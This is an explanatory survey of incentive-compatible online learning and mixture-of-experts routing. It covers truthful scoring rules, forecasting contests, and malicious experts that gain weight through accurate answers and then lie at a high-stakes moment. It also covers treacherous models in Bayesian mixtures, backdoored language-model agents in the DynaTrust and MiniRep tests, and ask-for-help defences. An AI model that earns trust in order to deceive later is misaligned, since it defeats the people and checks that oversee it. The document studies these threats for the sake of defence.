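In Roughgarden and Schrijvers' example, one forecaster believes an event has a 49 per cent chance and another is certain that it will happen. The first expects a loss of 0.4998 if it reports honestly and 0.49 if it reports 0, so it reports 0 for an improvement of less than 0.01. The second reports 1. With equal weights, their beliefs average 0.745, which clearly favours the event, but their reports average 0.5 because the almost undecided forecaster has cancelled out the certain one.

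This happens because absolute loss rewards a forecaster for reporting the median of its belief. The median is a sensible estimate of a candidate's share of the vote. But if the question is whether the candidate will win, the outcome can only be 0 or 1, so the median is also 0 or 1.

### Which updates make honesty pay?

The forecaster can't change its current weight w, so it chooses p to maximize

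w × [ b f(p, 1) + (1 − b) f(p, 0) ]

The expression in brackets is the expected score of a forecaster with belief b. By definition, honest reporting maximizes this score for every belief exactly when f is a proper scoring rule. The factor must also stay positive, which rules out scores without a lower limit, such as the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The quadratic score is bounded, so honest reporting is already the best choice under the standard update with quadratic loss in this model.

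Forecasters can't increase their expected combined weight by colluding to misreport. The expected total is a sum of terms that each depend on only one forecaster's report, so each forecaster still does best by being honest. Many truthful auctions, by contrast, stop rewarding honesty when bidders collude. The result assumes a fixed set of forecasters, however, and doesn't cover one who enters copies of itself.

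### The cost of honesty under absolute loss

A designer may still need low absolute loss, for example because the algorithm has to answer yes or no and every wrong answer counts equally. Weighting forecasters by a proper score then rewards something other than what the designer wants. Roughgarden and Schrijvers worked out how large the resulting loss can be over many rounds, as a multiple of the loss the best forecaster's beliefs would have incurred.

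| Update rule | How the algorithm answers | Forecasters | Worst-case multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss | Always the favoured outcome | Honest | At most 2 |
| Absolute loss | Always the favoured outcome | Seeking weight | At least 4 |
| Spherical score | Always the favoured outcome | Seeking weight | Between 2.2 and 3.41 |
| Absolute loss | At random, in proportion to support | Honest | 1 |
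| Quadratic score | At random, unless support is lopsided | Seeking weight | At most 2.62 |

The factor of 4 comes from a case in which two forecasters always give opposite reports of 0 and 1, and the algorithm is wrong in all of 100 rounds, for a loss of 100. One forecaster is wrong in each round, so the better one has a reported loss of at most 50. Now suppose each forecaster's belief was certain whenever it was right and barely on the wrong side of 50 per cent whenever it was wrong. The better one's beliefs then have a loss of at most about 25, a quarter of the algorithm's.

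The spherical score, which divides the probability p given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), removes the incentive to round. The forecaster who believes 49 per cent now expects a score of 0.707 from reporting 49 per cent and 0.51 from reporting 0. With this score, the algorithm's loss is at most 2 + √2, or about 3.41, times the best forecaster's. The randomized algorithm uses the quadratic score and lowers this bound to 2.62 times. It answers at random when the weighted average of the reports is between 38.2 and 61.8 per cent, and otherwise gives the favoured answer.

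Proper scores can't close the gap entirely because they reward caution. Someone who always reports 50 per cent has an absolute loss of 0.5 per round, and so, on average, does someone who reports 0 or 1 and is right half the time. Under the quadratic score, the cautious forecaster's loss is only 0.25 per round, while the other's still averages 0.5. The cautious forecaster gains weight without providing any information, and can then mislead the algorithm by being confidently wrong. Rules that aren't truthful can hide differences in belief. Under absolute loss, forecasters with beliefs of 1 and 49 per cent both report 0, so the algorithm can't tell them apart. Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that no natural algorithm of either kind, even a randomized one, can make regret per round shrink to zero when regret is measured against the forecasters' beliefs.

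These are worst cases, and the truthful rules did better in the paper's simulations. Ten simulated forecasters switched at random between well-informed and badly informed states, and they rounded their reports whenever the rule made rounding advantageous. After 10,000 rounds, the truthful rules' loss was about 1.02 times the best forecaster's, while the standard rule's had levelled off at between 1.15 and 1.2 times. After 200,000 rounds, the ratios were 1.003 and 1.14. The choice among truthful rules made little difference.

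### When forecasters want a larger share

If an algorithm doubles every forecaster's weight, none of them gains influence. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) therefore assumed that forecasters want a larger share of the total weight rather than just a larger weight. Under this assumption, a forecaster can gain by misreporting its beliefs when the standard update is used, even with quadratic loss, because the total weight depends on the outcome.

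Suppose three forecasters have equal weights and η is 0.4. Two of them report that rain is impossible, and the third believes the chance is 50 per cent. If it rains, the other two lose a lot of weight, so each unit of the third forecaster's weight makes up more of the total than it would if it stayed dry. The third forecaster should therefore report a higher chance of rain than it believes, and its best report is about 53 per cent. Misreporting raises its expected share by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, but even a gain this small means that a forecaster has to study its rivals before it can know what to report.

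Freeman and colleagues found a remedy in wagering mechanisms, in which each participant submits a forecast with a stake and the mechanism divides the pooled stakes according to accuracy. Their algorithm, Weighted-Score Update (WSU), treats shares of weight as the stakes. No money changes hands, unlike in a truthful auction for routing work. After each outcome,

new share = old share × [ 1 − η × (own loss − average loss) ]

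where the average counts each forecaster's loss in proportion to its share. Forecasters who beat the average take share from those who don't. The gains and losses cancel, so the algorithm never has to rescale the weights, which is the step that broke the standard update.

Take the three rain forecasters from the first section, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and reports of 60, 70 and 40 per cent, and keep η at 0.4. If it rains, their quadratic losses are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.36, and the average is

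0.5 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.179

A did slightly better than average, so its share becomes 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 × 0.019), or 0.5038. B rises to 0.3107 and C falls to 0.1855. If it stays dry, A ends with 0.4998, so if A believes the chance of rain is 60 per cent, it expects a share of 0.5022. If it reports 80 per cent instead, it gets 0.5158 with rain and 0.4718 without, which lowers its expected share to 0.4982.

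Here, A gets its highest expected share by reporting its true belief, whatever B and C report. A's new share falls linearly with its own loss, by 0.001 for every extra 0.01 of loss, and A has no control over the other terms. The report with the lowest expected loss therefore gives the highest expected share, and under a proper score that report is A's true belief.

The parameter η also limits how much of its share a forecaster can lose in one round. If forecasters staked their whole share every time, one bad round could leave an otherwise good forecaster with almost nothing, and it might take a long time to recover. With η set to √(ln K / T), the regret of WSU over T rounds with K forecasters is at most 2√(T ln K). For 10 forecasters and 1,000 rounds that is about 96, or less than 0.1 per round. Algorithms that ignore incentives can't guarantee a bound of lower order for losses in general,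 but they can do much better for quadratic loss.

Freeman and colleagues tested how much performance a truthful rule loses in practice, using a FiveThirtyEight contest in which people gave probabilities for American football games. In the 2018–2019 season, 302 of the 15,702 participants forecast all 267 games. On random groups drawn from those 302, WSU had almost the same regret as the standard multiplicative update. Hedge, a variant that multiplies weights by e^(−η × loss), did better than both. The next season gave similar results. However, every algorithm received the same recorded forecasts, and forecasters might have reported something else if they had known they were facing Hedge. The experiment therefore measured the performance lost by using a truthful rule, but not the benefit of discouraging misreporting.

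### Winner-take-all contests

Forecasting contests usually give the whole prize to whoever has the best total score. Even a proper scoring rule doesn't make people honest in such a contest, because the report with the best expected score may not give the best chance of coming first. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, give an example with one event whose true chance is 50 per cent. Alice reports 50 per cent, Bob 90 and Charlie 10. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though she is the best forecaster. If she reports 0 or 100 per cent instead, she wins half the time.

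More generally, a contestant who wants only to finish first benefits from a more variable score, even if the average score is somewhat worse, because finishing last is no worse than finishing second. The winner of a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, admitted that he had skewed his predictions of college basketball games away from his true beliefs.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proved that no deterministic rule for picking a single winner can be truthful. The paper's alternative, the Event Lotteries Forecaster mechanism (ELF), uses each forecast to set the odds of a lottery. With n contestants, the chance that contestant i wins is

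(1/n) × [ 1 + Sᵢ − (average score of the others) ]

where S is 1 minus the quadratic loss. If the event happens, Alice, Bob and Charlie score 0.75, 0.99 and 0.19, and their chances are about 39, 51 and 11 per cent. If it doesn't happen, Bob and Charlie swap places and Alice still has 39 per cent. Before the event, then, Alice has the best chance of the three, 39 per cent against 31 for each of the others. If she exaggerated to 100 per cent, hers would fall to 30.

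When there are several events, the mechanism runs one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This version is truthful as long as news about one event doesn't change the contestants' beliefs about another. Elections held on the same day would probably violate that condition.

The drawback is that luck plays a large part. With 100 contestants, one perfect and the rest hopeless, the perfect one wins each lottery only 2 per cent of the time, while each of the others wins just under 1 per cent. Frongillo and colleagues showed that, with n contestants, ELF needs on the order of n log n events to find a good forecaster, whereas picking the highest scorer needs only on the order of log n if everyone reports honestly.

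They also showed that a contest can match the slower growth by giving up exact truthfulness. Their rule, a form of multiplicative weights, picks each contestant as the winner with probability proportional to e^(η × total score). A small lead doesn't guarantee a win, so contestants gain little by gambling. When η is below 0.25, any report further than 4η from a contestant's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the other contestants do. At η = 0.0025, a contestant therefore has no reason to misreport a belief by more than one percentage point.

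A small η also makes the rule slow to favor better forecasters. At 0.0025, a contestant who is 100 points ahead of another is only 28 per cent more likely to win. The Kaggle contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. Suppose the organizers want a 95 per cent chance of picking someone whose average squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.1 of the best. The formulas of Frongillo and colleagues guarantee this after about 1,800 events if everyone is honest and the highest score wins, after 196,000 under multiplicative weights, and after 2.3 million under ELF. These are upper bounds, so fewer events may well be enough. But for a contest of ordinary size, the theory doesn't yet guarantee both honest reports and a winner whose accuracy is close to the best.

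### Forecasters who plan ahead

Under WSU, a forecaster who cares only about the next round does best by reporting its true belief. With two forecasters, the share that can move between them in a round is proportional to the product of their current shares, so a forecaster's prospects in the next round depend nonlinearly on the result of this one. Freeman and colleagues constructed a case in which one of two forecasters raises its expected share two rounds later by very slightly misreporting its belief in the first round. The gain was tiny, and they left open whether larger ones are possible.

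For forecasters who plan ahead, Freeman and colleagues proposed ELF-X, which adapts the lottery idea. Before each new event, it draws a winner for every past event and follows the forecaster with the most wins. Forecasters then do best by reporting their true beliefs, however far ahead they plan. On the football data, ELF-X's regret per game appeared to shrink over time, although nobody had proved that it must. It did worse than WSU, especially with many forecasters, and Freeman and colleagues expected WSU to be the better choice in practice even when forecasters plan ahead.

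Frongillo and colleagues then gave the first proof of vanishing regret with such forecasters, again using multiplicative weights. The proof lets a forecaster care about its chance of selection in any combination of future rounds. If the forecaster avoids any report that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, its reports stay within 4η of its beliefs, and η can be set lower when more rounds are expected. With 10 forecasters and the recommended η, a report can differ from the forecaster's belief by up to 6 percentage points if there are 1,000 rounds, and by up to 0.6 points if there are 100,000. The regret bound, which is relative to beliefs rather than reports, is about three times WSU's.

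This softens the earlier finding that standard updates aren't truthful. Forecasters can still gain by misreporting, but when η is small, their misreports are too small to do much damage. The proof assumes that forecasters regard events as independent and don't revise their beliefs or plans in response to one another's reports. Standard updates also still give forecasters a reason to spend time modelling their rivals instead of working on the forecast.

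### When the algorithm receives only one report

All these algorithms score every forecaster in every round, but the agency described in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) can afford to pay only one forecaster, say $1,000, to research each event. The chosen forecaster wants to be hired again. The others produce no forecast, so the agency learns nothing about them.

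The usual technique divides the chosen forecaster's loss by the probability of choosing that forecaster, which makes the estimate right on average. But if the agency had a 1 per cent chance of choosing a forecaster whose loss is 0.5, the estimated loss is 50, and the WSU formula could produce a negative share. WSU-UX, the version Freeman and colleagues designed for this setting, prevents this by sometimes choosing a forecaster uniformly at random. It remains truthful, but their bound on its regret grows with T^(2/3), while algorithms that ignore incentives achieve regret that grows with √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and the number of forecasters, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000.

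Mortazavi and colleagues proved that a better analysis couldn't remove the difference. In their hardest case, one of two forecasters is wrong for the first 1 per cent of the rounds and right in every later round. The early errors make its weight so small that its estimated losses become extremely erratic, and WSU-UX has regret of order T^(2/3) under any permitted settings.

That result applies to WSU-UX, not to truthful algorithms in general. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, showed that a small correction reduces its regret to about √(KT). The corrected algorithm slightly reduces the observed loss before estimating, with larger reductions for forecasters it rarely chooses. The update is still a linear function of the loss, so forecasters still do best by reporting honestly. They also designed a truthful algorithm that doesn't divide by the probability and has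 nearly the same regret. So when forecasters look one round ahead, an algorithm can keep exact honesty optimal with very little added regret, even if it receives one report at a time.

### Choosing several forecasters

Many organizers reward a group of forecasters. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2 per cent the title of "superforecaster" and perks such as paid conference travel. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) studies algorithms that choose m of K forecasters in each round. Running WSU with every possible group treated as a single forecaster would be impractical, because there are more than 75 million ways to choose just 5 people from 100.

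The first method adds random noise to each forecaster's total loss and selects the m forecasters with the lowest totals. Laplace noise, which produces large values fairly often, guarantees that a forecaster's best report stays close to its belief, but Gaussian (bell-curve) noise does not. The second method runs m copies of WSU. Each copy selects one forecaster, scoring candidates by what they add to those already chosen. This method is exactly truthful and also works when a second good forecaster adds less than the first, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of about √m.

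Sadeghi and Fazel compared the two on forecasts of 284 football games from the 2022–2023 season, choosing 5 people from groups of 20 and 100, and found similar regret. They simulated lies under the noise method by shifting each forecast by a random amount within their theorem's limit. Forecasters trying to win a place would choose the direction of the shift, so the test may understate the harm they could do.

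## Can a forecaster earn weight by being accurate and then misuse it?

Proper scoring rules encourage honesty in forecasters that want weight for its own sake. A forecaster that wants the combined forecast to fail also loses weight when it lies, but it can earn the weight back with accurate reports. Scoring therefore limits how often such a forecaster can lie and still keep its weight, but doesn't prevent it from lying.

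*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in a debate among ten language models that have to find the centre of a circle from its equation. Seven agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), while three that have built good reputations on earlier tasks answer (3, 1). If the system weights votes by reputation, giving each of the three a weight of 5 and each of the seven a weight of 2, the wrong answer wins by 15 to 14.

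### Lying and then recovering

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) analyses the smallest version of the problem, in which two forecasters answer a series of yes-or-no questions. One is honest and has probability μ of being right in each round. The other is malicious, knows every outcome in advance, and wants to make the algorithm's total loss as high as possible. The algorithm takes a weighted average of the two answers, and its loss is the absolute error of that average. Whenever a forecaster is wrong, the algorithm multiplies that forecaster's weight by a fixed penalty factor ε. If both are right or both are wrong, their shares of the total weight stay the same.

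If the malicious forecaster has to choose its whole plan in advance, lying every time is close to the best it can do. Its share of the weight soon shrinks to almost nothing, so the algorithm follows the honest forecaster and the average loss settles at 1 − μ. With μ at 0.8, equal starting weights and a penalty factor of 0.5, the lies add only about 1.26 to the expected total loss, however many rounds follow.

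A malicious forecaster that reacts to events can do more harm. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, constructed a simple cycle. The malicious forecaster lies when it has its starting share, ρ, and tells the truth when a penalty has reduced that share to

g(ρ) = 1 / (1 + (1/ρ − 1)/ε)

With ρ and ε both at 0.5, the reduced share is 1/3, and there are four possible rounds:

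| Malicious share | Malicious answer | Honest answer | Loss | Next share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | False | Right (80%) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | False | Wrong (20%) | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | True | Right (80%) | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | True | Wrong (20%) | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The malicious forecaster recovers only when the honest one makes a mistake, so in the long run it has the larger share in 20 per cent of rounds and the smaller share in 80 per cent. The expected loss is 0.6 in the first kind of round and 0.133 in the second, which gives an average of

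0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.133 = 0.227

The general formula is 1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − g(ρ)). The increase from 0.20 to 0.227 lasts as long as the cycle does, so over 1,000 rounds it adds about 27 to the total loss, compared with 1.26 for constant lying. Bayraktar and colleagues also proved that no adaptive plan can raise the long-run average above 1 − μ², which is 0.36 here.

All this depends on the malicious forecaster knowing the outcomes. Etesami and colleagues showed that without any information about them, it can do no better than toss a coin each time. It is then right less often than the honest forecaster and steadily loses its share of the weight.

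### A penalty that shrinks

A harsher penalty makes the cycle worse. If the factor is 0.01 instead of 0.5, the average loss rises to 0.278, because the same penalty applies to the honest forecaster's mistakes, and a single mistake is enough to restore the malicious forecaster's share. With a factor of 0.9, the average loss is only 0.204, but the milder penalty takes longer to shift weight to the better forecaster at the start.

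Bayraktar and colleagues therefore proposed a penalty that starts harsh and becomes gentler. In round t, the factor for an error is e^(−η), with η = √(8 ln 2 / t). That is about 0.79 in round 100 and 0.98 in round 10,000. They rely on a standard theorem for an algorithm that applies the current η to each forecaster's whole record, so that its weight is proportional to

e^(−η × total past loss)

The theorem limits the total loss over N rounds to the honest forecaster's loss plus about 1.18√N. Over 10,000 rounds the extra loss is at most 118, so the average loss per round is at most 0.212. As the number of rounds grows, the limit on the average falls towards the honest forecaster's 0.20, and the adaptive forecaster has no lasting advantage.

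The theorem assumes that the algorithm applies the current penalty to the whole record. The formula that Bayraktar and colleagues print instead applies each round's penalty once and never revises it, so the theorem doesn't cover it. With that formula, a malicious forecaster could tell the truth for the first 6,400 of 10,000 rounds, when the honest forecaster's errors are penalized heavily, and lie for the other 3,600, when its own are penalized lightly. It would keep most of the weight almost to the end, and the average loss would be about 0.36. The same plan fails much sooner if the algorithm recalculates the weights from the full record, because 100 old errors then count for no more than 100 new ones.

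### What a low average allows

The theorem is a no-regret guarantee, meaning that regret per round shrinks towards zero. Multiplicative weights algorithms have this guarantee only if the penalty suits the number of rounds. With a fixed penalty factor of 0.5, they lack it over an unlimited number of rounds, so the cycle can keep adding to the loss.

Even the corrected algorithm can fail badly in a single round. Suppose the malicious forecaster tells the truth 9,999 times and then lies. By then it has almost all the weight, so the algorithm's last forecast is almost entirely wrong. This adds about 1 to the algorithm's total loss, which is still far below the honest forecaster's total of about 2,000. But a low average loss is little help if the last question was whether to evacuate a town.

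Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the usual goal of vanishing average regret implicitly assumes that no mistake is catastrophic. They treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. A system with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through each round safely has an average loss of only 0.001, but a 63 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over 1,000 rounds.

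### The same problem in a Bayesian mixture

A Bayesian mixture gives each member a prior weight. After each outcome, it multiplies each member's weight by the probability the member gave that outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one. This is a multiplicative weights algorithm for the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the member gave the actual outcome.

Its guarantee is even stronger than the one above, and the proof takes two lines, which *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) sets out. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence of outcomes is the weighted sum of its members' probabilities. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for any one member, with prior weight w and probability P:

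P(mixture) ≥ w × P(member)

Taking −ln of both sides gives

total loss of mixture ≤ total loss of member + ln(1/w)

The extra loss doesn't grow with the number of rounds. If an honest member has a prior weight of 0.5, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that member's by more than ln 2, or about 0.69.

This limit still allows one serious error. Suppose an honest and a malicious member start with equal weights and answer ten unimportant questions. The honest member gives 50 per cent to each outcome, while the malicious one knows the answers and gives them 100 per cent. The malicious member now has 1,024 times the honest one's weight. The eleventh question is whether a dam will fail this week, and it does. The honest member had put the chance at 99 per cent and the malicious one at 0.1 per cent, so the mixture's forecast was about 0.2 per cent.

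| | First ten questions | Dam | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest member | 6.93 | 0.01 | 6.94 |
| Mixture | 0.69 | 6.23 | 6.92 |

The mixture has missed the one event that mattered, but its total loss is still slightly lower than the honest member's. The malicious member's accurate answers to ten questions that nobody cared about offset the loss from its lie.

The bound does limit how often this can happen. If one member always gives 100 per cent to the correct answer, the mixture can give that answer less than 50 per cent at most log₂(1/w) times, where w is that member's prior weight. The limit is nine times for a weight of one in a thousand and 100 times for one in 2¹⁰⁰. Weights this small can occur when the mixture includes every program of a certain kind, as in the universal-prior argument about predictors that might seek influence.

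### Asking when trusted members disagree

In the dam example, one member did give a warning, but its weight was too small to affect the forecast. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a system that asks for help when such disagreements arise. It imitates a person, the demonstrator, and keeps many models of what she might do. At each step, it does the following:

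1. Rank the models by current weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability, and ask the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over.

For the dam, the lowest probabilities are 0.1 per cent for failure and 1 per cent for no failure. A system using this rule would therefore have a 98.9 per cent chance of asking an engineer. The rule works only if α is below about 0.001. At 0.01, the system would discard the honest member before considering its forecast.

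Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model has a probability of at least 1 − α/w of never being dropped, where w is its prior weight. While it is kept, anything that would have been extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. Requests for help also become rarer over time. In a simulation, the imitator took over from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It had about half a million models to choose from and asked for help in an average of 487 of 32,768 steps. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

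The proven limit on requests is far weaker. It applies to the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and is proportional to 1/α³ and roughly to 1/w. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the limit is about 5 × 10¹⁵. The simulation suggests that far fewer requests may be enough, but its models were simple and none was designed to deceive.

A reply to Cohen's post about the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, explains why the number could be large. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted models, one of which is correct, and 1,000 decisions. In each decision, a single model disagrees with all the others. The dissenter is wrong in 999 decisions, but in one it is the correct model and the others recommend a catastrophe. The system can't tell which case it is in, so it has to ask every time. Cohen answered that real observations would eliminate most wrong models early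 on. That seems plausible for models that are merely mistaken, but it is less reassuring for models that predict accurately until a chosen moment.

Another reply sketches a rule for yes-or-no decisions that needs fewer requests. It assumes that treacherous models together hold at most a share s of the prior weight, and that the true model holds at least d. The system acts only if one answer leads the other by more than s or if no model supports the other answer, and otherwise makes a request. Early requests each remove about half of the remaining weight, and later ones each remove at least one model, so the total is roughly log(1/s) + s/d. If s is 1 per cent and d is 0.1 per cent, that is about 17 requests. But nobody knows these numbers for a realistic system, and one participant thought that s/d might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

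Querying a person also requires someone reliable who can answer in time. The true model, or something close to it, has to be among those the system includes. If all the trusted models share an error, their predictions won't differ and the system won't send a query.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's system instead asks a mentor for help when the current situation is unlike any in which it has seen the mentor act. They proved that, in general, a system that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor could always avoid one. The problem becomes solvable if what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, and if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes.

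*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to systems that must also perform well, and showed that regret per round and the rate of asking for help can both fall to zero. The regret bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T rounds, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million rounds is about 32,000 with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. A test for unfamiliarity alone also wouldn't catch a malicious forecaster that waits for a situation that looks familiar.

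### Weighting errors by stakes

If the algorithm had counted the dam question 1,000 times as heavily as the others, ten correct answers to easy questions wouldn't have offset the lie. Weighting errors by the harm they could cause prevents a forecaster from gaining influence on trivial questions and then misusing it on an important one. But someone has to estimate the stakes, and the algorithm still applies the penalty only after the harm is done.

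*Online Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses Using the Follow Perturbed Leader* (V'yugin, 2010) shows a mathematical limit on algorithms that choose one forecaster to follow in each round when losses can be of any size. In its counterexample, each round's loss is 40 times everything at stake so far, and it falls on whichever of two forecasters the algorithm is more likely to follow. The expected regret then never drops below 45 per cent of the total at stake. V'yugin restored the regret guarantee by requiring each new round to make up a shrinking share of the running total. Stake weighting is therefore most useful when there are many important rounds, and it can't provide a similar guarantee when one decision outweighs the whole record.

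*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on groups of language-model agents that write code together. Each agent has a trust score of a/(a + b). A safe action adds to a, an unsafe one adds much more to b, and both additions are larger for critical tasks. An agent with a long safe record still loses less trust for the same unsafe action. For example, an agent with a = 100 and b = 1 has a score of 0.99. If an unsafe action on a critical task adds 100 to b, the score falls to 0.50. If a had started at 1,000, the score would fall only to 0.91.

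In the experiments, some agents behaved normally until a trigger appeared, and about one task in six contained harmful material. DynaTrust blocked more than 86 per cent of the harmful behaviour, and its success rate was on average 41.7 per cent higher than that of AgentShield, an earlier defence. Trust scores were only partly responsible, because DynaTrust also screened the agents' instructions and sent suspicious ones to a jury of other agents. The test also gave it repeated chances to catch the same attacker. When an agent's score falls too low, DynaTrust replaces it with a copy that has a clean memory, which won't help if the harmful behaviour is built into the underlying model.

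### Capping influence

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) notes that many reputation systems rely for protection on secret algorithms, side information about who is malicious, or avoiding high-stakes uses. A cap on influence can work without any of these. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes one for sites that predict what a user will like. The system records how far each rating moves the prediction and, once the user has given an opinion of the item, works out whether the change helped or hurt. It then limits the rater's next change so that the greatest possible harm is no more than the rater's net contribution so far plus a small allowance of c/n.

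Here n is the largest number of fake identities the designer expects from one attacker, and c is the total damage the designer will accept. If n is 100 and c is 1, each new identity can do at most 0.01 of harm before it has reduced any errors. A rater that has reduced errors by a total of 3 can later add up to 3.01, for a net harm of 0.01.

An attacker can therefore still gain influence and then misuse it, but can hardly do more harm than it has done good. This guarantee is useful when all errors are about equally harmful. It would not have saved the dam unless the designer had measured good and harm by what was at stake. A fixed cap on each forecaster's weight would limit the damage in every round, including the most important one, but, as in AdaBoost, it would also limit the influence of the best members.

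The cap also discards useful ratings from honest newcomers. The information lost per honest rater grows with log(n/c), and Resnick and Sami proved that any equally robust system must lose information at this rate in the worst case, so no useful system can withstand an attacker with unlimited identities. The guarantee also covers only the immediate harm from a rating, not the harm it does by distorting later predictions.

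MiniRep, a method from Zhang and colleagues, reduces an agent's weight if its latest answer looks wrong or manipulative, whatever its record, and caps the total weight of agents that run on the same underlying model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it got 66.75 per cent right without an attack and 61.95 per cent under attack, compared with 54.37 per cent under attack for the best alternative. The scores under attack are averages over seven kinds of attack, only two of which involve building a reputation first. MiniRep has to know which agents share a model. It also judges answers partly by how well they agree with the others, so an agent may lose weight when it is the only one that is right.

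## Can one expert capture the routing inside a mixture-of-experts model?

A forecaster that loses weight in a pool still makes forecasts and can earn the weight back. Inside a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that the router passes over doesn't run at all, so it learns nothing and may never recover. In top-k routing, the standard design from the first section, the router runs only the K experts that score highest on a token. Expert i's score is zᵢ = wᵢ · x, where x is the vector that represents the token and wᵢ is a vector that the router has learned for that expert. The router turns the scores into weights with the formula

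sᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, softmax gives them weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With K = 2, the layer uses only the two experts with the largest weights and returns 0.64E₁(x) + 0.24E₂(x). Some models first rescale these two weights to sum to one.

### How an early lead grows

The router and the experts learn at the same time, and only the experts that ran on a token learn from it. An expert that scores slightly higher at the start therefore gets more tokens, becomes better at handling them and then scores higher still. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic and warns that neglected experts can become permanently "dead".

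Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduced the process to two identical experts. Each choice raises the chosen expert's score with strength a, while all scores decay at a rate γ. A temperature T controls how much a difference in scores matters. If y is the first expert's lead, its share of the tokens is 1/(1 + e^(−y/T)), and the lead changes at the rate

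a tanh(y / 2T) − γy

The first term widens the lead and the second shrinks it. An even split is stable as long as a is no greater than 2γT. With γ and T both at 1, the experts share the tokens equally when a is 1.5, but when a is 3, one expert, determined by chance, ends up with 93 per cent. The imbalance is also hard to undo. When a is 3, a constant push in favour of the neglected expert has no lasting effect until it exceeds about 0.42, at which point that expert suddenly takes the lead.

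Neither expert in this model has an aim, and the rule treats them identically. The winner gains influence through selection alone, so influence can become concentrated without an attacker or an expert that pursues it. An expert that does pursue influence is a separate possibility.

It is harder to say whether the winning expert deserves its influence. By the end it is probably the better expert, but that may be only because it got the training. The router gets no data on how the other expert would have done with the same tokens, just as an agency that pays one forecaster per event learns nothing about the rest.

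### Balancing the load

The most common remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. For N experts it is

N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that went to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave it. With four experts in perfect balance, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 0.25, and the penalty is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.0. If all the tokens go to the first expert and the average probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. Training can't adjust fᵢ directly, because it is a count, so it lowers Pᵢ for the experts with the most tokens.

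Developers multiply the penalty by a small coefficient, such as 0.01 in the open model OLMoE, so a complete collapse adds only 0.018 to the loss. It can add even less if the router's preferences are weak. If the router assigns the first expert a probability of 0.28 and each of the others 0.24 for every token, top-1 routing still sends every token to the first expert, but the penalty is only 1.12 before it is multiplied by the coefficient.

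*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) explains why some imbalance usually remains. The load-balancing penalty's corrective effect is proportional to the current imbalance, so it vanishes when the load is balanced. If the main training objective keeps favouring one expert, the two effects cancel while some imbalance is still present. A larger penalty coefficient reduces the remaining imbalance but interferes more with learning the task.

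Expert-choice routing guarantees a balanced load by having each expert take a fixed number of tokens. If there are eight tokens and each of four experts takes its four highest-scoring tokens, each token gets two experts on average. But one token may get all four experts, and another may get none. The choice also depends on the other tokens in the batch, which is awkward for a model that generates one token at a time.

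Bias-based balancing adds a bias to each expert's score when the router picks the top K experts, but not when it weights their outputs. After each training step, the bias rises by a fixed amount for experts that got too few tokens and falls by the same amount for those that got too many. Suppose two experts have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, and only the first has a bias, of −0.03. The router now picks the second over the first, but still gives its output a weight of 0.38. The changes in bias add up until the loads even out, so they can remove a persistent imbalance that the penalty would leave in place.

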